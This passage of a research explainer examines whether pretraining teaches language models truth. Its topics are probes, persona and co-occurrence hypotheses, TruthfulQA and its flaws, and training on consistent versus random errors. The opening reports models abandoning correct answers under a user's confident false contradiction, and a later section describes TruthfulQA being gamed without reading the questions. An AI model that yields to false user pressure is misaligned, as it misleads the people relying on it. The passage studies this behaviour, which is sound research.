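| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7 | 54.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 67 | 92.5 | 100 | 87.1 |

A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so whatever Llama had stored was still there after it adopted the false answer. The failure is in how the model uses the fact in that context. People also sometimes accept a confident contradiction of a fact they know, so adopting the false answer doesn't show that the model never had the right one. The four models differ greatly in what they answer afterwards. The DeepSeek model adopted false answers about as often as Llama did, but then gave the right answer every time in the same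 conversation.

The two follow-up questions were worded differently, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 46 of Llama's failures. They ended every conversation with the same request that the model answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. Llama answered correctly in 16 cases when it had the full conversation, and in 42 when it had only the question and a neutral reply before the request. Since Llama had been told to ignore the user's claims, politeness is a poor explanation for the errors. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

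The form of the pressure mattered too. Twelve other ways of contradicting the models were on average 13 to 29 percentage points less effective than the study's standard one, depending on the model. In a test of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, 70 of 167 conversations led to a false answer when the earlier false claims were presented as assertions, but only 13 did when the text marked them as unverified quotations. A single score for resistance to pressure therefore depends as much on the script as on the model. Most of the models were also small. Six larger ones, with up to 120 billion parameters, adopted 87 false answers but answered correctly in 79 of those cases when asked again in the same conversation, so Llama's result may not apply to stronger systems.

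To track the truth, a model has to accept correct objections and resist false ones, so ignoring users altogether would not solve the problem. When a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question again in two new conversations, with different wordings, and kept the answer only if the two agreed. On two of the models, this reduced persisting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations left out the correction along with the pressure.

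## Why would predicting text teach a model what is true?

The main reason to expect text prediction to teach a model what is true is that truth can help with prediction. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognised the first claim as false could better predict the second, so training would reward it for recognising the falsehood even though nobody had labelled either claim. The pretraining penalty takes no account of truth, so without this benefit we might expect a model to repeat any falsehood that appears more often than the truth, and to be unable to tell the two apart.

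### Recognising the writer

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to recognise kinds of writer. The paper treats the training text as the work of many "agents", such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, each with its own beliefs and style. No agent is right about everything, but the more truthful ones may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The paper calls such a group a persona. According to its persona hypothesis, a model infers from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful persona is writing, and continues accordingly. The model can do this only if the truthful writers in its training text share features.

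To test whether a model makes this inference, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and Alpaca, an instruction-trained model. They trained linear probes on Alpaca's hidden states as it processed each question, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe scored about 65% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, which was better than guessing. Alpaca had not yet produced any of its answer, so the signal must have come from the question. For example, a question that takes a myth for granted might suggest an unreliable source. Topic alone can't explain the result, because the probes also beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories.

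Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions concern unrelated facts, so the model could not answer the test questions by repeating facts from the fine-tuning answers. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on untruthful answers and, as a control, on two sets of general questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that they themselves judged truthful.

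| Fine-tuning | New TruthfulQA questions (%) | Separate set of misconceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| General questions (TriviaQA) | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| General questions (MS MARCO) | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on falsehoods clearly carried over to the separate set. Training on truths raised the score on that set by only five points, well within the margin of error of about ten. The larger gain on TruthfulQA may partly reflect its format, since many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can learn to repeat misconceptions in general than that it can learn to avoid them. Alpaca had also gone through post-training, so the results don't isolate what it learned from predicting text.

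To test the claim about shared features, the researchers needed to control the training text, so they trained a small network from scratch on equations written by invented agents. Each operator in the equations had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. In one version of the text, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and the others did so at most 20% of the time. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group.

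They then introduced new agents whose equations left out one operator. When the text contained a truthful group, the model predicted that a new agent who had been truthful so far would also be truthful about the missing operator. Without such a group, it predicted a false answer for the most truthful new agent, because the existing agent most similar to that one was wrong about the operator. In the version with a truthful group, probes could read both the true and the false answer from the hidden states, whichever agent was writing, so the network had apparently computed both answers and selected one.

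This supports the idea that models group writers, but the model had no way of learning which group was right. The researchers chose the "true" meanings at random, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would not have changed how the model learned. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features a real model uses to group writers, or whether those features are related to truth. If the main feature is a formal style, a model would group a well-edited conspiracy site with reliable sources.

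A persona can also lead a model to say false things. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, give the example of a model that denies all knowledge of DNA while playing Darwin in 1882. They ask whether such role-play changes only a model's output or also its internal representation of what is true.

### The value of spotting a false statement

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If it is right, a model could benefit from checking each statement against what it has already learned, even if all the writers had the same style.

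They tested this idea in an artificial world where every text has the form

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A hidden bit T applies to the whole sequence. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and the generator draws both attributes at random from a list of n. T does not appear in the text, but a model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris can infer it by checking whether "Paris" appears in second place.

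We can calculate how much doing this improves the prediction of y′ by comparing two models that have both memorised every correct attribute. We measure the penalty in bits, using base-2 logarithms.

One model ignores the first pair. When n is large, its best policy is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/n. Its average penalty is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ)/n) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ n

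The other model infers T from the first pair. If T is 1, it predicts y′ with certainty and pays nothing. If T is 0, every attribute is equally likely and it pays log₂ n. Its average penalty is

(1 − ρ) log₂ n

The difference between the two penalties is the gain from knowing T:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the amount of information in a coin toss that comes up heads with probability ρ. If half the sequences are true,

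H₂(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit

and if 99% are true,

H₂(0.99) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

A gain of 1 bit doubles the probability the model typically gives the actual next word, while a gain of 0.08 bits raises it by about 6%. Most of the smaller gain comes from the rare false sequences, where a model that has inferred T gives the actual attribute 100 times the probability that the other model does. If every sequence were true, the gain would be zero.

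### Comparing the expected attribute with the observed one

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a very small network could infer T. Their network has one layer with a single attention head, which combines information from x, y and x′ in the hidden state used to predict y′.

Training gives the subject and the attribute opposite effects on this blend. "France" adds the attribute that the network expects, "Paris", and subtracts "France". When "Paris" follows, it subtracts "Paris" and adds "France", so the contributions cancel. If "Rome" follows instead, it subtracts "Rome" and adds "Italy". Nothing cancels, and the hidden state is left with

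+ Paris − France − Rome + Italy

The hidden state is therefore a longer vector after a false pair than after a true one. This difference affects the prediction through normalisation, a standard step in language models that rescales every hidden state to the same length. Rescaling multiplies a shorter vector by a larger factor, so the part that points to the correct second attribute ends up larger after a true pair, and the network predicts that attribute with more confidence. After a false pair, the prediction is spread more evenly across the possible answers, and the leftover "Paris" competes with the correct answer to the second question.

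Normalisation also lets a linear probe detect the difference. In the simplest case, the remainders from "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris" are exact opposites, so any set of weights that pushed one towards "false" would push the other towards "true". The researchers prove that no linear classifier can separate true from false pairs before normalisation. But each hidden state also contains a fixed marker for its position in the sequence. Suppose the marker has size 1, and the whole vector has length 1.4 after a true pair and 2 after a false one. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 shrinks the marker to about 0.71 for the true pair and 0.5 for the false one, so a probe can separate them with a cut-off of 0.6.

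### Memorisation first, truth later

The researchers then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with ρ set at 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model had memorised the correct attributes. It gave them a probability close to 1 even in false sequences, so it was not using the evidence in the first pair. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after around 7,500 batches, or nearly a million sequences, when its accuracy rose suddenly. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false sequences.

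This order makes sense because a model can't detect that "Rome" is wrong until it has learned to predict "Paris". Higher values of ρ delayed the second phase, as we would expect from the smaller gain. It still occurred when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all of them were. Surprisingly, the simpler network used for the mathematical analysis did develop a truth direction from true sequences alone. Its attention was fixed, so it could not exclude the first pair. When the researchers let attention change, the model learned to attend only to x′. The comparison between expected and observed attributes can therefore arise without any reward for inferring T, at least in a network with fixed attention.

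Rewarding the model for spotting falsehoods doesn't make it more truthful. In this world, one false statement makes another more likely, so a model that predicts better gives the correct answer less often after a falsehood. It responds differently to true and false claims, but it doesn't keep giving a true answer when irrelevant circumstances change, so it meets only half of the definition of truth-tracking.

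Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases when they trained small networks of up to nine layers on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as people's birthplaces and languages. They paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. The experiment therefore shows that a model will use this co-occurrence when it is present, but not that ordinary text contains it. Each network also learned only one relation, such as birthplace, so there is no evidence that what it learned would carry over to other relations, as a general sense of truth would.

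### Looking for the effect in large models

If models learn from ordinary text that false statements tend to appear together, a false statement in the prompt should make a correct completion less likely. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with statements about the languages people speak. The probability of the correct word was 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after true ones.

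The result fits the hypothesis, but it has other explanations. BERT also lost many correct answers after a single misleading word. All the statements were about languages, so Llama may have inferred only that names in this text were a poor guide to languages. The true statements may also have raised the probability by serving as examples. False statements about another subject, such as chemistry, would better test whether Llama had inferred that the whole text was unreliable.

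They also tried to change the model's output by steering, which means adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. They averaged the hidden states for true statements and for false ones, took the difference, and added three times that difference at the eleventh layer. The correct word generally became more likely, even after false statements. This shows that the direction affects the model's output, which a probe's accuracy does not show. Truth directions in large models must also pass harder tests, such as negation.

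To see when this sensitivity develops, the researchers examined copies of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary web text, saved during training. Each prompt contained statements that were all true or all false, followed by a factual statement to complete. In the table, AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true context above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the difference in entropy, which measures how much more widely the model spread its predictions after false statements than after true ones.

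| Training step | Correct completions (%) | Probe AUC | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 40,000 | 72.7 | 0.76 | 0.329 |
| 80,000 | 82.2 | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see some resemblance to the two phases in Pythia, because entropy kept rising late in training while recall improved more slowly. But the phases are much less distinct than in the small model. The probe had already improved by step 3,000, when Pythia could complete only a quarter of the facts. The researchers suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They also found no sign that normalisation created the truth signal in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. The small network therefore shows one way such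 a signal could arise, but it probably arises differently in Pythia.

A more recent study raises doubts that sensitivity to truth grows steadily. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of OLMo 3, a family of open models, saved at different points in pretraining. They showed each copy some obvious claims with correct labels, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and asked it to label less obvious ones. One was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, which is true but sounds false. Performance rose and fell sharply between copies, although scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable.

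The models may have retained the facts throughout these swings. The labelled examples fit both the rule "say whether it is true" and the rule "say whether it sounds true", so a model could have the right information and follow the wrong rule. Still, a model with a dominant sense of truth should have settled on the first rule.

Wen and colleagues also found that models use a persona inconsistently. They gave OLMo 3 32B about a hundred unremarkable biographical details of a historical figure, written as that person's answers to questions. From two trillion tokens of training onwards, the model could name Hitler from such details about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that depended on his identity, such as who his doctor was, varied between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next. The persona hypothesis requires a model to recognise a writer and to reliably apply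 what it has learned about that writer, but a model can evidently do the first without the second.

### Do false statements cluster in real text?

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is a claim about what people write, so it needs evidence from ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a collection in which annotators labelled events by whether they happened. Of the roughly 71,000 events with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both have this label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, roughly twice as high, so they concluded that false assertions cluster.

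But Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, define the negative label as marking events that certainly did not happen, rather than false assertions. They told annotators to judge "based solely on the provided text". One of their examples is a sentence about a driver who braked and reversed the engine but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the negative label because the driver did not stop, even though the sentence reporting this may be true.

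The source of the documents makes this more of a problem. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who compiled the original collection, *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. Almost a third are about military conflicts. An accurate article about a failed siege might mention an attack that never came and a wall that did not fall. The figures therefore show that reports of non-events cluster, which would reward a model for expecting one such report to follow another, but they do not show that an article with one false claim is likely to contain more.

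Some of this clustering may come from the annotation. Li and colleagues instructed annotators that if an event did not happen, any event it depended on should also get the negative label. This rule would produce groups of negative labels within a document, though it is unclear how many.

The effect would also be weak if we took the labels at face value. In MAVEN-FACT, finding one certain-false event in a document would raise the chance that another event there was certain-false from about 2.1% to 4.3%, whereas in the artificial world, if one attribute is false, the next is certain to be drawn at random. A single event's label would give only about 0.0003 bits of information about another's, although a model could combine evidence from many statements.

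None of this refutes the hypothesis. It is plausible that false claims cluster on conspiracy sites, in spam and in the writing of people who don't check their facts. Measuring this would require checking the claims in a broad sample of web pages against independent sources, then counting how often the false ones appear together. MAVEN-FACT can't measure this, so for now the hypothesis rests on its plausibility and on the indirect evidence from Llama and Pythia.

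### True or merely frequent

Better evidence of clustering would not settle what the hidden bit represents. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that, in their artificial world, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. With ρ at 0.5 and 512 attributes, the correct attribute appears in just over half of a subject's sequences, while each wrong one appears in about 0.1%. The model learns the most common attribute and treats any other as false.

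If the generator had consistently paired France with Lyon, the same network would have treated "Paris" as a sign of an unreliable text. Its hidden state would have shown the same cancellation, and its predictions would have improved by the same amount. The random errors in this world are also unusually easy to detect, whereas people's mistakes tend to agree with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that small models preferred correct answers to random errors, but not to errors that followed a single consistent rule.

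The network therefore detects disagreement with the majority of its training text. This makes a model somewhat sensitive to truth on subjects where most writers are right and the mistakes vary. Where most writers make the same mistake, it would lead the model to treat the correct statement as false.

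## Which falsehoods does training filter out, and which does it keep?

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test built from mistakes that many people share. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. For example, GPT-3 repeated the common myth that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. Other errors come from learning too little. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812 instead of 152,643, an answer it is unlikely to have copied. A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should get more arithmetic right but also repeat popular myths more often.

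### Larger models and popular myths

The researchers wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They tried their early questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false. Even "I have no comment" counted, so they also scored whether each answer was informative. The table's last column is the third column divided by the second.

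| Model | True (%) | Informative (%) | True and informative (%) | Share of informative answers that were true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 20 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 19 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 19 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 | 20 |

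A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions. The paper's best-known finding is that the largest model in each family was generally the least truthful.

The last column suggests that the small models scored higher mainly because their answers contained less information. When a model gave an informative answer, it was right about a fifth of the time whatever its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. A multiple-choice version is better evidence that size reduced truthfulness, because the models did not write the answers. GPT-J was 12% less truthful on it than the smallest GPT-Neo, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

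On the 380 questions that nobody had tried on the largest GPT-3, its average truth score was lower than the smallest model's, at 0.28 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing questions it got wrong would lower its score whatever the cause of its errors, but that cannot explain the gap on these questions. GPT-J, which played no part in choosing the questions, also did worse than smaller related models. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not the main problem.

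By early 2022, the researchers had added results in which scores rose with size again among the largest models from three developers. Two of these models had extra training or prompting to make them helpful, and the third, DeepMind's Gopher, was pretrained on text filtered more heavily for quality. The improvement was slow, and a straight-line projection put InstructGPT at only 48% on the multiple-choice task with 10²⁰ parameters. Still, the earlier decline evidently depended on the text and the training method, so it is not a general law of pretraining.

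*HalluLens* (2025) notes that developers went on to report TruthfulQA scores in many of their technical papers, but warns that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. A more serious problem is that a system can pick the right options without seeing the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% this way on the original multiple-choice version. The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer of similar form and length. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performed close to human level on it.

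The new version of TruthfulQA has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can tell the true answers from the false ones without seeing the questions. The classifier uses six surface features, including whether an answer opens with a negation, how much hedging it contains and its word count. The researchers released a cleaned set of 476 pairs. Today's high-scoring models have also had post-training, and the questions have been public since 2021, so a high score on TruthfulQA is now poor evidence that a model discarded common misconceptions during pretraining.

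### Scattered errors and consistent ones

More people repeat a popular myth than a slip in arithmetic, and they all repeat the same thing. Researchers can't vary the frequency of an error separately from its consistency in ordinary text. In the preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov held frequency fixed and varied only the consistency of the errors. He trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

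For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the text, the errors were random, so a wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In the other, the errors were coherent, meaning that all problems of the same type followed the same false rule. If the rule were a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong solution would always expand 3 × (2x + 5) to 6x + 5 and end in 2x + 5.

The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution and see which is more probable. This is misleading when an error can take several forms. Suppose there are 12 possible wrong answers and the model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text, without knowing which error to expect. It gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5 / 12 ≈ 0.042 to each wrong one. The correct answer wins every comparison, by a factor of 12, even though the model puts as much probability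 on error as on truth. Krestnikov therefore used what he calls the aggregate share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

In this example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.042) = 0.5. It stays at 0.5 however many forms the error can take, so only a share above 0.5 is evidence that the model favours correct solutions.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution won (%) | Random errors: aggregate share (%) | Coherent errors: aggregate share (%) |
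|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, and 59.4% on a separate set of problems. This is a real preference, but it is about nine points above the neutral 50%, whereas the pairwise comparison would suggest 37 points.

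Small networks give some probability to answers that never appeared in their training text, so their low figures don't show that they preferred errors. In a related experiment with no errors in the text, the smallest network still gave about a third of its probability to wrong answers. On the separate set of problems, networks from 12 million parameters upwards preferred correct solutions.

When the errors were coherent, every network gave the correct solution the higher probability in slightly under 50% of pairs. The shares fell below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest network's share was 49.3%. He found the same result in ordinary prose, using paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half of the training text he replaced names consistently, so that "France" always became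 "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". The networks gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs.

Unequal frequencies widen the gap between random and coherent errors. When every correct solution had four random errors beside it, the correct one held 36.1% of the probability, though it made up only 20% of the solutions. Random errors competed with each other as well as with the truth, whereas coherent errors don't compete with each other. The network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A popular myth is more like a coherent error, because the people who repeat it agree with one another.

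### Why consistent errors survive

Krestnikov originally explained these results by compression. A network has limited capacity, and a rule, true or false, takes up far less of it than thousands of unrelated mistakes. If this is why training filters out random errors, it should also filter out a false system more strongly when that system takes more capacity to store. He tested this prediction in two experiments, and neither confirmed it.

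In one experiment, each type of problem had up to ten false rules, and he picked one at random for every problem. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the correct solution went from winning 47.0% of pairs to winning 90.1%, but its aggregate share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the other experiment, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus a number from a fixed table, which he lengthened from one entry to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors. The pairwise gains came from the network's uncertainty about which error to expect. He has withdrawn the claim that false systems lose more heavily when they are harder to compress, and now says that the idea of compression prompted the work but that he has not measured it as a mechanism.

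A further experiment suggests that the result depends on whether the network can predict the error. Krestnikov again made each wrong answer by adding a number to the right one, but this time varied the method for choosing that number. The table shows results for a 474-million-parameter network on unseen problems, always scored against the same set of possible errors.

| How the text chose the error | Correct answer's aggregate share (%) |
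|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 |
| By a calculation on all the numbers in the problem, which the network failed to learn | 54.8 |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8 |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2 |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4 |

The correct answer lost its advantage when the network could learn which error to expect. The contrast between random and one-digit errors also appeared in networks of up to 3 billion parameters. Despite the 43.4% figure, the network still preferred the correct answer to the error that the text would have used, giving it about 65% of the probability shared between the two. The fall could reflect less confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the wrong system. The two sets of training problems also differed, so the networks may not have been equally good at arithmetic.

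Consistency alone does not guarantee that a false rule survives. In the experiment with the table of numbers, a table with a single entry means that the text always adds the same number, so the error is completely consistent. Yet the correct answer still received 55.6% to 63.0% of the probability, depending on the size of the network. Krestnikov observes that this rule altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but he has no tested explanation.

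This is one author's unreviewed work on artificial mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models. In his texts, the false rule also conflicted with little else. A builder who multiplied out brackets wrongly would order the wrong amount of timber, and someone might write about it. Ordinary text contains many such conflicts between false beliefs and other facts, which could help a model reject even a consistent error. Pairwise accuracy against a coherent rule did rise in a variant with chained verification, but he did not measure the aggregate share there. Myths about bad luck or the character of Librans conflict with fewer facts than false arithmetic does, which may be one reason they last.

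### What is true and what sounds true

A model might also judge a claim by how plausible it sounds, whether or not anyone has written it down. To detect this, Wen and colleagues designed a test in which the prompt labels obvious claims and the model has to label less obvious ones. Its two parts are 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

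The two parts test different weaknesses. A model that accepts "Frogs are reptiles" may have learned the mistake from people who make it. But people who write about the conductivity of silver presumably tend to get it right, so the right answer should be more frequent in the training text. A model that rejects a true claim about it is more likely relying on a general sense of what such claims should sound like than copying a common error.

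This did not steadily improve during pretraining. Wen and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and of Apertus, another open family, with up to 70 billion. In both families, the models' labels alternated between tracking truth and tracking plausibility. Answers in the wrong format could not have caused the swings, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible labels.

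In a related test, the prompt contained sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. OLMo 3 32B solved 81% of the final sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary mathematics problems were stable, so it had not forgotten how to subtract in between. A single extra training step hardly changed the model's probabilities, so the swings did not come from noise in individual updates. Averaging the parameters of five saved copies of the model reduced the swings on this type of test but did not remove them.

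Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which wins. To test this, they trained one copy further on text chosen to favour calculation, and it consistently calculated the sums. Text chosen to favour pattern-matching had the opposite effect. They did not try this with the truth test, so it is unknown whether choosing the text could make a model reliably prefer truth to plausibility.

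The truth test also has a weakness, because the correct answer is "true" for every surprising truth and "false" for every misconception. If a model became more or less inclined to answer "true" during training, its score would rise on one part and fall on the other, even if its ability to tell true claims from false ones stayed the same. Swings in which both scores rose and fell together would be better evidence of a change in that ability. Across their tests, Wen and colleagues found that the same saved copy of a model often did well on one dataset and badly on another meant to measure the same thing, though larger models were more consistent.

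### Learning which sources to discount

People often judge conflicting claims by who made them. A model could do the same in training by learning more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous forum. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can produce this behaviour.

The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, in two stages. The text in the first stage included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. It also included questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fitted the definition, so a question about what xyz did had the answer "queen". For the other tag, the answers never fitted, so a question about where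 the person with Socrates's alias lived might have the answer "Britain".

The second stage contained only new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered in line with the definition more often if the definition had the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded treating the tags differently, and the training penalty was almost the same for both, so the model had learned from the first stage how much to absorb from each source.

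The effect depended on how well the tags predicted reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and how well the model absorbed a definition depended on how well it fitted the answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the few false definitions from the reliable source more than the few true ones from the unreliable source. The source's reputation influenced the model more than the evidence about the particular claim. This is often sensible, but it would also lead the model to keep a good source's occasional mistakes.

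Krasheninnikov and colleagues think it more likely that the tag affects learning itself than that the model stores each definition with its source and checks the source before answering. When the model processed a question about an alias, a linear probe could not tell which tag the definition had carried, which is evidence against stored sources. Their measurements also suggest that, after the first stage, an adjustment that makes a reliable definition more probable tends to make the matching answers more probable too, while an adjustment for an unreliable definition does so less. The model would then have absorbed less from the unreliable source without keeping any record of why.

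Other results make it harder to say that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, which disappeared when they trained on both stages together. The main effect was absent whenever the definition gave the person's name before the alias, in line with the reversal curse. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size, so it may be stronger in today's models. But the data were artificial, and real web pages rarely label reliable and unreliable sources so clearly.

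A label can also help for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a result from Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful training documents and found that the model then answered questions about those documents better. In that experiment, a document was useful if its subject came up often in the training text, whether or not other documents agreed with it.

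In the alias experiment, a source was reliable if its definitions matched the answers elsewhere in the text. Like the network in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial world, the model therefore learned to favour statements that matched the rest of its training text, whether or not that text was true.

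## Do hidden states carry a signal of truth that survives negation?

A model that writes falsehoods might still separate true statements from false ones internally. Researchers test for this with probes, and many look for a truth direction, a single direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. But a probe may respond only to how strongly two names are associated, which adding "not" hardly changes. This may be why the probes that Singh and colleagues trained on RoBERTa and similar models failed on negated statements, though those models were small and learned by filling in missing words.

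### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a probe, a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had designed earlier that year. Azaria and Mitchell had used about 6,000 labelled statements on six topics, including animals, companies and scientific facts, and the probe did well when trained on the hidden states for five topics and tested on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for LLaMA 30B, a base model with 60 layers, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

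| Layer | Facts (% correct) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, after training on negated companies (%) | Companies (%) | Negated companies (%) | Negated companies, after training on negated facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Like the probes of Singh and colleagues, these probes often scored below 50%, because they were responding to something that "not" left unchanged. More training helped only a little. The probes in the fourth column were trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies, and scored at most 60.1%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that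 correlates with truth in plain statements but not in slightly different ones.

### Why a probe trained on affirmative sentences gives reversed answers

A small example shows how this can happen even when the hidden states encode whether a statement is true. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the two names in the sentence are strongly associated and −2 otherwise, regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

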